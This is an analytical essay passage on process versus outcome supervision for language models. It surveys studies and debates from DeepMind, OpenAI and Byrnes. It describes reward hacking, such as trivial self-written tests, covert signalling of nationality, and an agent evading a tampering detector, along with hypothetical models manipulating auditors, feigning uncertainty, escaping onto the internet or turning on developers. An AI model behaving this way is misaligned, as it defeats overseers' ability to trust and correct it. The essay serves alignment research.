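$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;-\; H_b(P_e) \;-\; H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is how much the model's written thoughts $Z$ reveal about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model had worked out before writing, $R$. The first term on the right is how uncertain the verdict $D$ was at that point. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's remaining error rate, $P_e$. The third is how uncertain the verdict would still be to someone who knew which steps were correct.

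Suppose the verdict is a coin toss before the model starts writing, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the model ends up right 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In maths, knowing which steps are right nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the third term is close to zero. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels left half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

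More of that doubt remains for agents, models that use tools such as search engines and databases over many steps. An agent can fail because it missed a necessary action, even if every step it took was reasonable. On a benchmark of agent runs, the same kind of training improved the models' accuracy at finding the first bad step by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The two benchmarks use different scores, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But Fan and colleagues also found that each point of improvement in the verdicts improved step-judging more in maths than in agent tasks.

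The method can fail in maths too. One older model kept getting better at judging whether solutions were correct, while its judgement of individual steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. The method also helped far less when a model had to output labels without writing any reasoning, raising its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

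### The tampering argument

Outcome supervision has a different problem when a model's actions can affect the person or machine that scores it. None of the word problems involve this, so Uesato and colleagues argue the point without testing it. Their argument is close to Karnofsky's account of process supervision, in which feedback never depends on what happens in the world.

In DeepMind's example, an assistant earns reward for its user's total satisfaction. If it spends January nudging the user towards simple requests, it will get better ratings in February and March, and training on the total will reinforce the nudging. If the user instead rates each action separately, and each rating affects only the action it describes, the ratings in March may still go up, but they no longer add to the reward for what the assistant did in January. The assistant could still nudge its user, but training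 doesn't push it to.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the alternative of keeping the outcome measure, watching for tampering and penalising it works only when somebody can detect the tampering. It is hard to say how anyone would establish that an assistant had shifted its user's preferences, and many harmless-looking decisions could add up to a large effect. Developers who repeatedly patch a measure might fix the most noticeable problems and leave the cause in place.

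The argument goes back to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's method, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its probabilities for choosing each action). It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose an agent can either do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press it. Now suppose the agent is trained with decoupled approval and chooses each action half the time. Half of the ratings for working arrive after a button press, so they average (1 + 11)/2 = 6. Ratings for pressing the button average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The button adds 5 to both averages, so working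 still rates 1 higher, which is its true advantage.

The general proof takes one line. Let $\delta(k)$ be the true approval of the rated action $k$, let $c$ be the corruption caused by the action that the agent carried out, and let $\pi$ be the policy. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

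The corruption term separates out because the agent drew the two actions independently. Its last factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so the corruption drops out.

Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, which the agent can change by pushing the blocks. The table shows four ways of training the agent, along with an agent that could not alter its feedback.

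| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Immediate approval, not decoupled | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The second row is the best evidence for the claim about patching. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers suggest that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent.

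Most of the reduction in tampering came from rewarding each action with immediate approval and ignoring later rewards, before decoupling was added. The approval was unusually good because it came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge how actions would turn out, including actions the agent never carried out. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the simulated world, notes that the simulation contains few ways to tamper compared with the real world.

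The proof also relies on the assumption that the corruption affects all ratings equally. An assistant that persuaded its user that persuasion is helpful would violate this assumption, because it would raise the ratings of persuasion in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and think the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Later work at the same company showed that rating each step isn't enough on its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness as soon as the model had written them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, because easy tests raised the later reward for the code. With the same graders, but with each step trained only on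 its own score, the model wrote better tests, and its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so this says little about how often ordinary models would do the same.)

The ratings also have to be independent of outcomes. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide whether to approve them, using data in which nationality predicted the right decision. When they rated each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The same problem could affect PRMs that score a step by how likely it is to lead to a right answer.

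Training each step separately doesn't remove hacks that fit into a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. It could also reduce performance, because the model won't learn good strategies whose value its overseers don't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead for early-2025 systems.

### Maths and other domains

The most testable forecast in the 2022 paper is that outcome and process feedback would agree more closely in maths than elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas in other domains bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. They therefore believed that training on outcomes would encourage sound reasoning more in maths than elsewhere.

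Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning on a set of 500 maths problems. But when models judged which of two chatbot replies was better and explained why, the explanations for correct choices were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such judgments.

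Some of that gap could come from how each was measured. For maths, a model compared each solution with a reference solution. For the chatbot replies, it checked whether the explanation raised the same main points as a human critic, but a sound explanation can raise different ones. Wang and colleagues tested a few ways of grading the explanations on 49 examples, and the best version of this approach agreed with human labels on about nine in ten of them.

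They attribute the difference to guessing, since a random choice between two replies is right half the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges that Fan and colleagues trained on maths solutions also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and most of them still learned to check steps. It seems to matter just as much whether checking the steps is the best way to get the verdict right.

Agent tasks are closer to the cases that DeepMind had in mind. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied models acting as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke a procedural rule, depending on the model and the setting. For example, the agents misstated company policy or reported details that weren't in the database. The percentages are high partly because a run failed if it broke any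 of six conditions, including leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5, one of the three models under test, did most of the judging.

Human experts found fewer problems in a similar setting when they labelled every step of 1,000 agent runs for *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Across four kinds of task, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. These figures aren't comparable with trace error, which counts whole solutions rather than steps. On the customer-service tasks, 8% of steps were wrong and successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, which works out at about one wrong step per successful run. The wrong steps are probably concentrated in fewer runs than that suggests, because annotators also marked later steps as wrong if they depended on an earlier mistake.

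These results fit the forecast that good outcomes are a poorer guide to good process outside maths. They don't show how much outcome training contributes to the problem, because the models had been through several kinds of training. The experiment on judges comes closest to testing this, and there training on outcomes improved step-checking less in agent tasks than in maths.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs that output only scores picked out correct maths solutions better than the equivalent ORMs. Across 14 subjects including law and psychology, the two were about equal, and an ORM that wrote out its checks before scoring a solution performed best overall. One might have expected PRMs to have their biggest advantage outside maths, where outcomes reveal less about the steps.

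This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. The study measured how often a judge helped to select the right answer, so a false positive counted as a success. The step labels for the 14 subjects also came from another language model, whereas people had labelled the maths steps. Lee and colleagues think that errors in those labels hurt the PRMs, as did long solutions in which a model made a mistake and then corrected it. The result does show that process supervision depends on good step labels, which are harder to get outside maths.

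DeepMind advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Uesato and colleagues note that in chip design, engineers can measure a layout's power consumption and area directly, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Completeness is the harder condition to meet. The answer check on GSM8K is fully reliable and would be enough for someone who only needs to know how many face masks to buy, but it would be incomplete for a maths tutor, whose pupils also need an explanation that makes sense.

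## OpenAI's 2023 case that process supervision is safer and stronger

Ought feared that outcome-based training would outperform process supervision, and DeepMind found that the two methods produced about as many right answers. Six months after DeepMind's paper, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that process supervision did better even when only the final answer counted. If that held generally, companies would have a commercial reason to choose the method its advocates considered safer. But OpenAI compared two kinds of reward model and did not use either to train a model to write solutions.

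### The step labels

The problems came from MATH, a public set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. The researchers moved most of the test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing. The solutions came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had learned only to predict text, with some extra training on mathematical writing. The researchers also trained it briefly on some of its own solutions that had reached the right answer, to teach it to put each step on a new line. This resembles one round of *STaR*, but it was meant only to fix the format.

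Human labellers then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Negative means incorrect or unreasonable, while neutral covers ambiguous cases such as a valid step that is a poor idea. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The labeller judges "Let's call the numerator x", then "So the denominator is 3x-7", and so on. For nearly all the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Lightman (2023) said in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the work, that the labellers included maths and physics PhD students who wanted a job like teaching assistance for slightly more pay. OpenAI released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

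The labels weren't fully independent of outcomes. OpenAI gave the labellers the correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. A labeller who sees that a solution is leading to a different answer has a reason to look harder for a mistake.

The labels also contain little information about false positives, meaning solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, so the labellers rarely had the chance to catch false positives. Lightman and colleagues also scored their reward models only by final answers and did not report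 trace error, which DeepMind had measured.

### Choosing one solution out of 1,860

To score a whole solution, OpenAI multiplied the PRM's estimates for its steps. If the estimates for three steps are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 0.17.$$

The product is the probability that every step is correct if each factor is the probability that a step is correct *given that the earlier ones were*. The data fit this reading because labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM learned to judge only steps that followed acceptable ones.

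Because the step scores are multiplied, one bad step is enough to ruin a solution's score, and small doubts about many steps also lower it. Ten steps rated 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so the rule is slightly biased against long solutions. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score, which made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

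GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The judge scored them, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The baseline was majority voting, which used no judge. People discuss MATH problems online, so GPT-4's training data might have included some of them. The researchers therefore also used recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, with 100 solutions per question.

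| How the system chose an answer | 500 MATH problems | 234 recent exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM leads the ORM by 29 problems, or about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models selected from the same solutions. The exam results also favour the PRM. The ORM did worse than a plain vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competition maths.

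The PRM's lead also grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger search turned up more wrong solutions that it scored too highly. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but outscores every correct one, the chance of including such a solution is 1% in a set of 10 and 84% in a set of 1,860.

This is the closest the study came to testing reward hacking. Nobody trained GPT-4 to fool the ORM, but picking the highest-scoring solution from a large sample was enough to find ones that did. The PRM's results did not decline on these problems, although it also missed errors. It accepted a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10, and it missed that a solution counted only one ball Bob could return to Alice when there were two.

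### Comparing labels on the same solutions

The gap between the PRM's 78.2% and the ORM's 72.4% doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. OpenAI trained the PRM on solutions chosen because they were convincing but reached wrong answers. Training the ORM on the same solutions would have handicapped it, since nearly all of them would have been labeled incorrect. OpenAI instead trained it on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which made its training set more than ten times as large. The ORM's labels were also flawed, because the answer check marked solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

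Collecting more human labels to separate these effects would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small judges on the same sets of solutions with three kinds of label. These judges were built from models with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. The table shows the three kinds of label for the digit-cancelling trace and for a longer solution with a wrong answer, assuming that the large PRM detects the mistakes.

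| Source of the label | 16/64 = 1/4 by cancelling the sixes | Wrong answer, first mistake at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Correct | Incorrect |
| Large PRM, one label per solution | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Large PRM, one label per step | Step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect | Steps 1–5 correct, step 6 incorrect |

The reward models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, from one solution per problem to 200. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and those trained on the answer check did worst. The researchers attribute the difference between the two outcome-trained models to false positives. In his talk, Lightman attributed the remaining advantage of step labels to their denser feedback, and thought much more data might close that gap.

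This comparison is fairer than the large-scale one, but it relies on the large PRM labelling steps accurately. The small reward models learned to reproduce its labels, including its mistakes. The researchers also chose an arbitrary threshold, counting a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's labels for whole solutions the more relevant baseline, but they leave readers to decide. They think that MATH arguably overstates the problem of false positives and that answer checking would look better in domains less prone to them. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had instead expected maths to make outcome supervision look unusually good.

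Both could be right, because "other domains" covers very different tasks. A flawed solution can sometimes reach a short numerical answer by luck, but a flawed program is less likely to pass hundreds of varied tests that way. DeepMind was thinking of cases such as user satisfaction, where bad behaviour can directly improve the rating.

### Credit assignment

OpenAI attributes the PRM's advantage to easier credit assignment, which means working out which part of an attempt caused its result. An ORM learns only that a solution failed and has to infer where it went wrong. This is hardest on difficult problems, where most solutions fail and one more failure adds little information.

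The difference can be large, by a rough estimate. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, learning that one attempt failed conveys $\log_2(1/0.95) \approx 0.07$ bits of information. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its location conveys another $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

This also helps to explain why DeepMind found so little difference in final answers. DeepMind had far fewer step labels than outcome labels. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only when there was more of it.

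Comparing the two methods per solution doesn't settle which is better value for money. Without an answer key, a person has to read a solution up to its first mistake to know that it is wrong, so marking where the mistake occurs takes almost no extra work. That was one of OpenAI's reasons for having labelers stop at the first mistake. But MATH has an answer key, and a developer who can check answers automatically can produce outcome labels at almost no cost and use more of them to make up for how little information each one carries.

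### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance given up by using a safer training method. In the talk, Lightman gives the example of an aligned model that can't cut corners to meet its objectives. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", because they considered the PRM safer and it was also better at picking right answers. They hoped this could lead more developers to adopt process supervision. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds the qualification "at least in the math domain".

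Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. A method with a negative tax would avoid this disadvantage and weaken the incentive to use outcome-based methods that worried Ought.

But Leike also counts development taxes, which include paying people for feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes, the delay before a model is ready. OpenAI's result covers only performance. Lightman said the labels were so expensive that the team got only one attempt at the full process with GPT-4. He added that the cost of human data rises in proportion to its quantity, and that harder maths requires rarer experts. The development tax was therefore positive and likely to rise.

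OpenAI's claim that process supervision is safer rests on argument. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, uses that term for an AI system that is more capable *because of* its alignment properties. OpenAI showed that a judge trained with process supervision picked more right answers than one trained with outcome supervision, but it didn't measure whether any system was more honest, easier to oversee or less likely to exploit its reward.

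Lightman and colleagues write that nobody knew how broadly the performance result would generalise beyond maths. Process supervision should transfer well in one respect, because it doesn't need a final answer to check, a point Lightman made when an audience member asked about proofs. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models typically failed to generalise even to maths problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

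*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Labels made this way are a form of outcome supervision.

### No training on either reward

The study's main limitation is that GPT-4 stayed the same throughout. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve the solution generator with reinforcement learning, and that they use "process supervision" to mean only how they trained the judge. In his talk, Lightman called training models to write better solutions an open question.

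OpenAI's public descriptions blur the difference between training a judge and training the model that writes solutions. Its announcement says that process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in ways that people approve of. That describes using the PRM as a reward, but in the study the step labels trained only the judge. Lightman likewise contrasted the result with end-to-end optimisation, which he said often produces reasoning that people can't interpret, but the study didn't train a solution writer end to end.

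A PRM that is good at selecting among a model's solutions can still be a poor reward for training. Suppose 1% of the solutions contain a mistake that the PRM misses, and these score 0.9, while the rest average 0.3. If the PRM is used only for selection, the model doesn't change, and it keeps making the mistake 1% of the time. If each round of training instead makes solutions more common in proportion to their scores, the mistake spreads as the test-editing trick did in the earlier calculation, from 1% of solutions to 45% in four rounds.

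The same loop could make an ORM's blind spots worse, so the omission doesn't favour outcome supervision. But because of it, the 5.8-point lead on MATH doesn't show which reward would produce the better model, or the more honest one. DeepMind had trained models on scores from both kinds of judge and got almost identical results, but on much easier problems and with few step labels.

### What OpenAI forecast about gaming

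Lightman and colleagues warn of reward hacking in one sentence. They call outcomes an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour and write that, in the worst case, relying on them could produce models that become misaligned "after learning to exploit the reward signal". The 2024 conference version has the same wording.

This is weaker than Ought's forecast. Ought expected gaming eventually, while OpenAI's researchers wrote only that it could happen in the worst case. They gave no date or frequency and named no kind of task. Such a statement is hard to falsify. They were much firmer in claiming that outcome-trained models "regularly" reach right answers by incorrect reasoning, though their evidence for this was thin.

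"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not test its claim about exploitation, but cited three works to support it. One is DeepMind's 2022 paper, in which Uesato and colleagues list the tampering argument among motivations "yet to be empirically validated". They cite the other two works for that argument, so the three sources aren't independent.

The second is a theoretical paper. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward in a situation $s$, written $\dot R(s)$, from the reward that the agent observes:

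$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The function $C_s$ describes any corruption. One example is a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, but it lost every race.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can reliably avoid such traps if any corruption is possible. For every world with true rewards $\dot R(s)$, there is a mirror-image world with true rewards $1-\dot R(s)$ and a different corruption, in which the agent observes the same thing. Whatever the agent does, it will do badly in one of the two, and its worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half the largest possible. The theorem shows that an agent can't always recover its designers' aims from rewards alone, but not how often a language model trained on maths answers or unit tests would find something to exploit.

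The third citation, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes a hypothetical company that trains a powerful model with human feedback and other performance measures across many kinds of tasks. The model understands how its training works, and because the people rating it make systematic errors, it sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead with only basic precautions and this kind of training scales far enough.

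Like Ought's argument about proxies, this one partly applies to process supervision too, since people who rate steps also make systematic errors. OpenAI's researchers call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought, but in practice it would reward whatever chain of thought the PRM scores highly.

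## What sceptics of process supervision expected

The main critics of process supervision doubted that supervising steps would solve the problem of gaming, or that a company doing it could compete with one that trained on results. They didn't claim that outcome measures were safe from gaming. Byrnes made the most detailed case in July 2023, in the essay that followed the long exchange with Karnofsky. A broader argument drew on the history of AI, in which general methods with a lot of computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built around human ideas of how to do a task.

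### The thinking behind a printed step

Byrnes described a model asked to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks for a while and prints a first step, then thinks again and prints the next. The printouts look like a sensible process, but each is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. Byrnes considered it "almost a shell game" to call this process-based, because a supervisor who rates the printouts is still rating outcomes, though smaller ones.

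Byrnes also thought the sales pitch confused a plan with a hope. Developers audit some of the printouts and train on the ratings, and they hope that nothing dangerous happens between printouts. But a model could spend its thinking time working out how to escape onto the internet, then print a message meant to win over whoever read it. Developers could set traps for such a model and penalise it when it fell into one. That would at least be the beginning of a plan, but the safety would then come from the traps rather than from process supervision.

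This objection is stronger when an AI can do more thinking between printouts. Ought wanted as little of that thinking as possible, and Byrnes set its version aside as a different proposal. Byrnes was open to the idea that a language model can't plot much in the computation behind a single token, but thought that tightly limiting hidden thinking would also stop an AI from getting much done. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's version, in which labellers read the written reasoning, though not the computation behind it.

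### Steps that please the auditor

Byrnes expected auditing to train a model to propose steps that look better to the auditors than they are, which is also a form of reward hacking. At first the model would explain its proposals clearly, because auditors can see the point of a well-explained step. The explanations would then become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or into plain disinformation where the auditors couldn't check them.

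Even so, Byrnes considered it much less bad than manipulating auditors into helping an AI escape, and tentatively accepted Karnofsky's view that a habit of overselling proposals won't lead to an AI catastrophe. That is reasonable if catastrophe is the only concern, but a model that has learned to write convincing explanations of bad steps would be of little use to someone who wants correct proofs or honest research.

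### What Byrnes conceded

Byrnes distinguishes two ways that training could produce an AI that seeks power. In the gradual one, the model occasionally does something slightly illicit in the real world, such as gaining money or influence by manipulation, and does better at its task as a result. Nobody notices, so training reinforces the behaviour, and the model gets bolder and better at hiding it. In the sudden one, the model never does anything like this during training, then turns on its developers when it has a real opportunity.

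Byrnes concluded that Karnofsky's version of process supervision solves the gradual problem. Each training update covers only a period when the model had no access to the outside world, so it can't reinforce anything the model did there. A model might still escape confinement by accident, benefit from it and learn to do it more often. Byrnes found this far-fetched, or at least preventable with ordinary computer security.

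Byrnes conceded a lot here, because the gradual route is close to what Ought and Karnofsky had warned about. He agreed with them about how outcome rewards could go wrong, and agreed that one form of process supervision would prevent it.

Sceptics expected the sudden problem to remain, because a model can acquire long-term aims even if every reward concerns only the next step. Planning, inventing new strategies and predicting the auditor's reaction all help a model do well in audits. Predicting what a step would lead to also helps, since auditors care about that and are partly right about it. If the model comes to want certain things to happen later in the project, and acting on that desire usually produces steps that auditors like, training will strengthen the desire.

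One reply is that training would discourage the model whenever it gave up reward now for something later. Byrnes accepted this, but thought the two would rarely conflict under normal conditions. He expected them to conflict in an unfamiliar situation, such as a real chance to escape, when correction would come too late.

The same argument applies at least as strongly to outcome supervision, which directly rewards planning for later results. Karnofsky thought that process supervision made this kind of failure less likely, and Byrnes conceded that outcome supervision might be even worse. So the argument shows that process supervision might not be enough, but not that developers would do as well without it. The argument is also hard to test, because a model with such aims would behave well in ordinary conditions.

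### A worker who cares only about the next step

In 2023 Byrnes thought the alignment tax of process supervision "might be zero or negative right now", because AI systems weren't yet very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. This is compatible with the negative tax OpenAI had reported in maths that May. But Byrnes expected the tax to be very high near transformative AI, perhaps so high that an AI trained this way couldn't do anything significant.

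Byrnes starts by imagining an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it goes out. The employee expects the boss to then read the email, judge whether sending it would have been a good idea, and send the employee to heaven or hell. When the world doesn't end, the employee starts the next email with the same belief. By contrast, ordinary employees who don't care about their company's success still care a little about consequences, because they know that people will read their emails and reply, and that they have a performance review in two months.

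This worker isn't trying to advance the project, and will do so only as far as the boss can tell useful emails from ones that merely look useful. Suppose the project is to design an aeroplane, and the worker proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. That could be an excellent question, but a boss who hasn't followed the design can't know whether it is. Byrnes argues that the boss must not only recognise a good proposal but also be able to pick it out of a thousand or a million similar ones that would achieve nothing.

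A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that one of $N$ proposals is useful, that the boss always approves it, and that the boss also approves each useless one with probability $\varepsilon$. If the worker picks at random among the proposals that would pass, the chance of getting the useful one is about

$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,\varepsilon}.$$

If only one proposal is useful and the boss wrongly approves 1% of the others, the chance that an approved proposal is the useful one is about one in eleven with a thousand proposals and about one in ten thousand with a million. For an even chance with a million proposals, the boss could wrongly approve only about one useless proposal in a million.

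The assumption of random choice is too pessimistic for a language model, which learns from human writing before anyone audits it and would favour questions that engineers really ask. Byrnes was writing about AI that learns by trial and error, somewhat as brains do, and warned that the argument might not apply to language models. The problem is also smaller in maths, where a written solution contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it. If Byrnes is right, the tax should be low for maths problems and high for long projects whose details only the AI knows.

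Auditors would find it especially difficult to judge the AI's requests for information. In another example, the AI proposes spending $225 on an official laser-safety standard because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. It might already know the answer and be claiming to be unsure because that looks diligent. The auditors can work out whether they would be unsure in its place, but they can't tell whether the AI is unsure without a way to read its thoughts. Training would therefore favour requests that seem useful to the auditors over requests for information that the AI needs.

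The last drawback is that process supervision can discourage good actions that people don't understand. Byrnes's example is move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in AlphaGo's style. If an auditor had rated each move by how sensible it looked, AlphaGo might have learned not to play move 37.

Longer audits with help from AI would reduce these drawbacks, though Byrnes didn't think they would eliminate them. An auditor can also recognise a good idea they couldn't have come up with, so a model trained on audits could still surpass its auditors. Byrnes worried that all these complaints had good answers that a harder search would have found.

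### The bitter lesson

The case from history is older than the dispute over process supervision. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives four main examples:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
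- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Computer vision.** Neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen.

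Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

Ought's founders largely accepted this, and described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Ought hoped that most systems would still be largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based training, when transformative AI arrived, and thought the world would probably be in good shape if they were.

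Sutton's lesson applies better to some kinds of process supervision than to others. He was writing about knowledge that researchers build into a system, and a literature-review pipeline that people have split into subtasks clearly fits that description. A process reward model (PRM) fits it less clearly, because people decide which steps count as good but a neural network learns to recognise them. OpenAI's PRM also gained more from a larger search than its outcome reward model did. The chess example supports search more than training on results, since the 1997 program did little learning. All four of Sutton's examples come from fields where success is easy to measure, unlike the thirty-year forecasts that Ought cared about.

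Sutton's argument is about performance and gives no reason to think outcome rewards are safe. A system that finds its own strategies can also find exploits that nobody foresaw. Someone can believe both that outcome-based training will prevail and that it will lead to models gaming their rewards, which is roughly what Ought feared.

Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, made a more qualified version of the argument in *Stanford CS25*, an April 2024 lecture. Chung warned against teaching machines "how we think we think", because nobody knows how human thinking works at a low level. Chung argued that structure based on such ideas helps at first but later limits progress. Chung didn't recommend removing all structure at once, because some amount works best for any given amount of computing power, and a method with too little may not work at all. The mistake, in Chung's view, is to leave the structure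 in place when more computing power becomes available.

Chung was comparing neural network designs, not kinds of reward. If the argument extends to rewards, step labels could have been useful in 2023 and a hindrance later. Byrnes also forecast early success and later trouble, but expected the trouble to come from auditors who can't keep up. OpenAI's result on MATH is weak evidence against either of them, because both would expect process supervision to do well early on.

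In slides made after the release of o1, Jason Wei of OpenAI gave a reason for preferring reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, though this was an explanation in hindsight and not a forecast. He contrasted most of the reasoning on the internet with the inner "stream of thought" that developers want, in which a model tries an approach, decides that it seems wrong and tries another.

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules for labelling and scoring, one wrong step was enough to ruin a solution's score, even if the model corrected it in the next line. An answer check would give the same solution full reward if its final answer was right. Different rules could allow for corrected mistakes, so the problem is with those rules more than with process supervision itself.

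### Where the two sides disagree

| Disputed point | Evidence for the advocates | Evidence for the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Does outcome training produce unsound reasoning in maths? | Trace error rises during training, or stays high as accuracy improves | Trace error falls as accuracy improves |
| Does it produce models that exploit their graders? | Exploits spread during training and return in new forms after developers fix the checks | Better checks eliminate them, or capable models leave easy exploits alone |
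| Does rewarding steps avoid both problems at a bearable cost? | Models trained on steps have fewer of these faults and perform about as well | Models learn to fool the step judge, or fall far behind on difficult work |

Byrnes, Sutton and Chung made no forecast about trace error. The sceptical answer to the question about maths extends the bitter lesson by assuming that only sound methods keep producing right answers across a large and varied set of problems. A fair test would measure the same model before and after outcome training and exclude false starts that the model later corrects, which DeepMind's measure included.

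There is less disagreement about graders. Byrnes accepted that training could reinforce exploits that nobody noticed. Vendrov was more hopeful that developers could predict such failures and guard against them. Exploits that keep appearing after developers have had a chance to respond would be stronger evidence against Vendrov's view than a single exploit.

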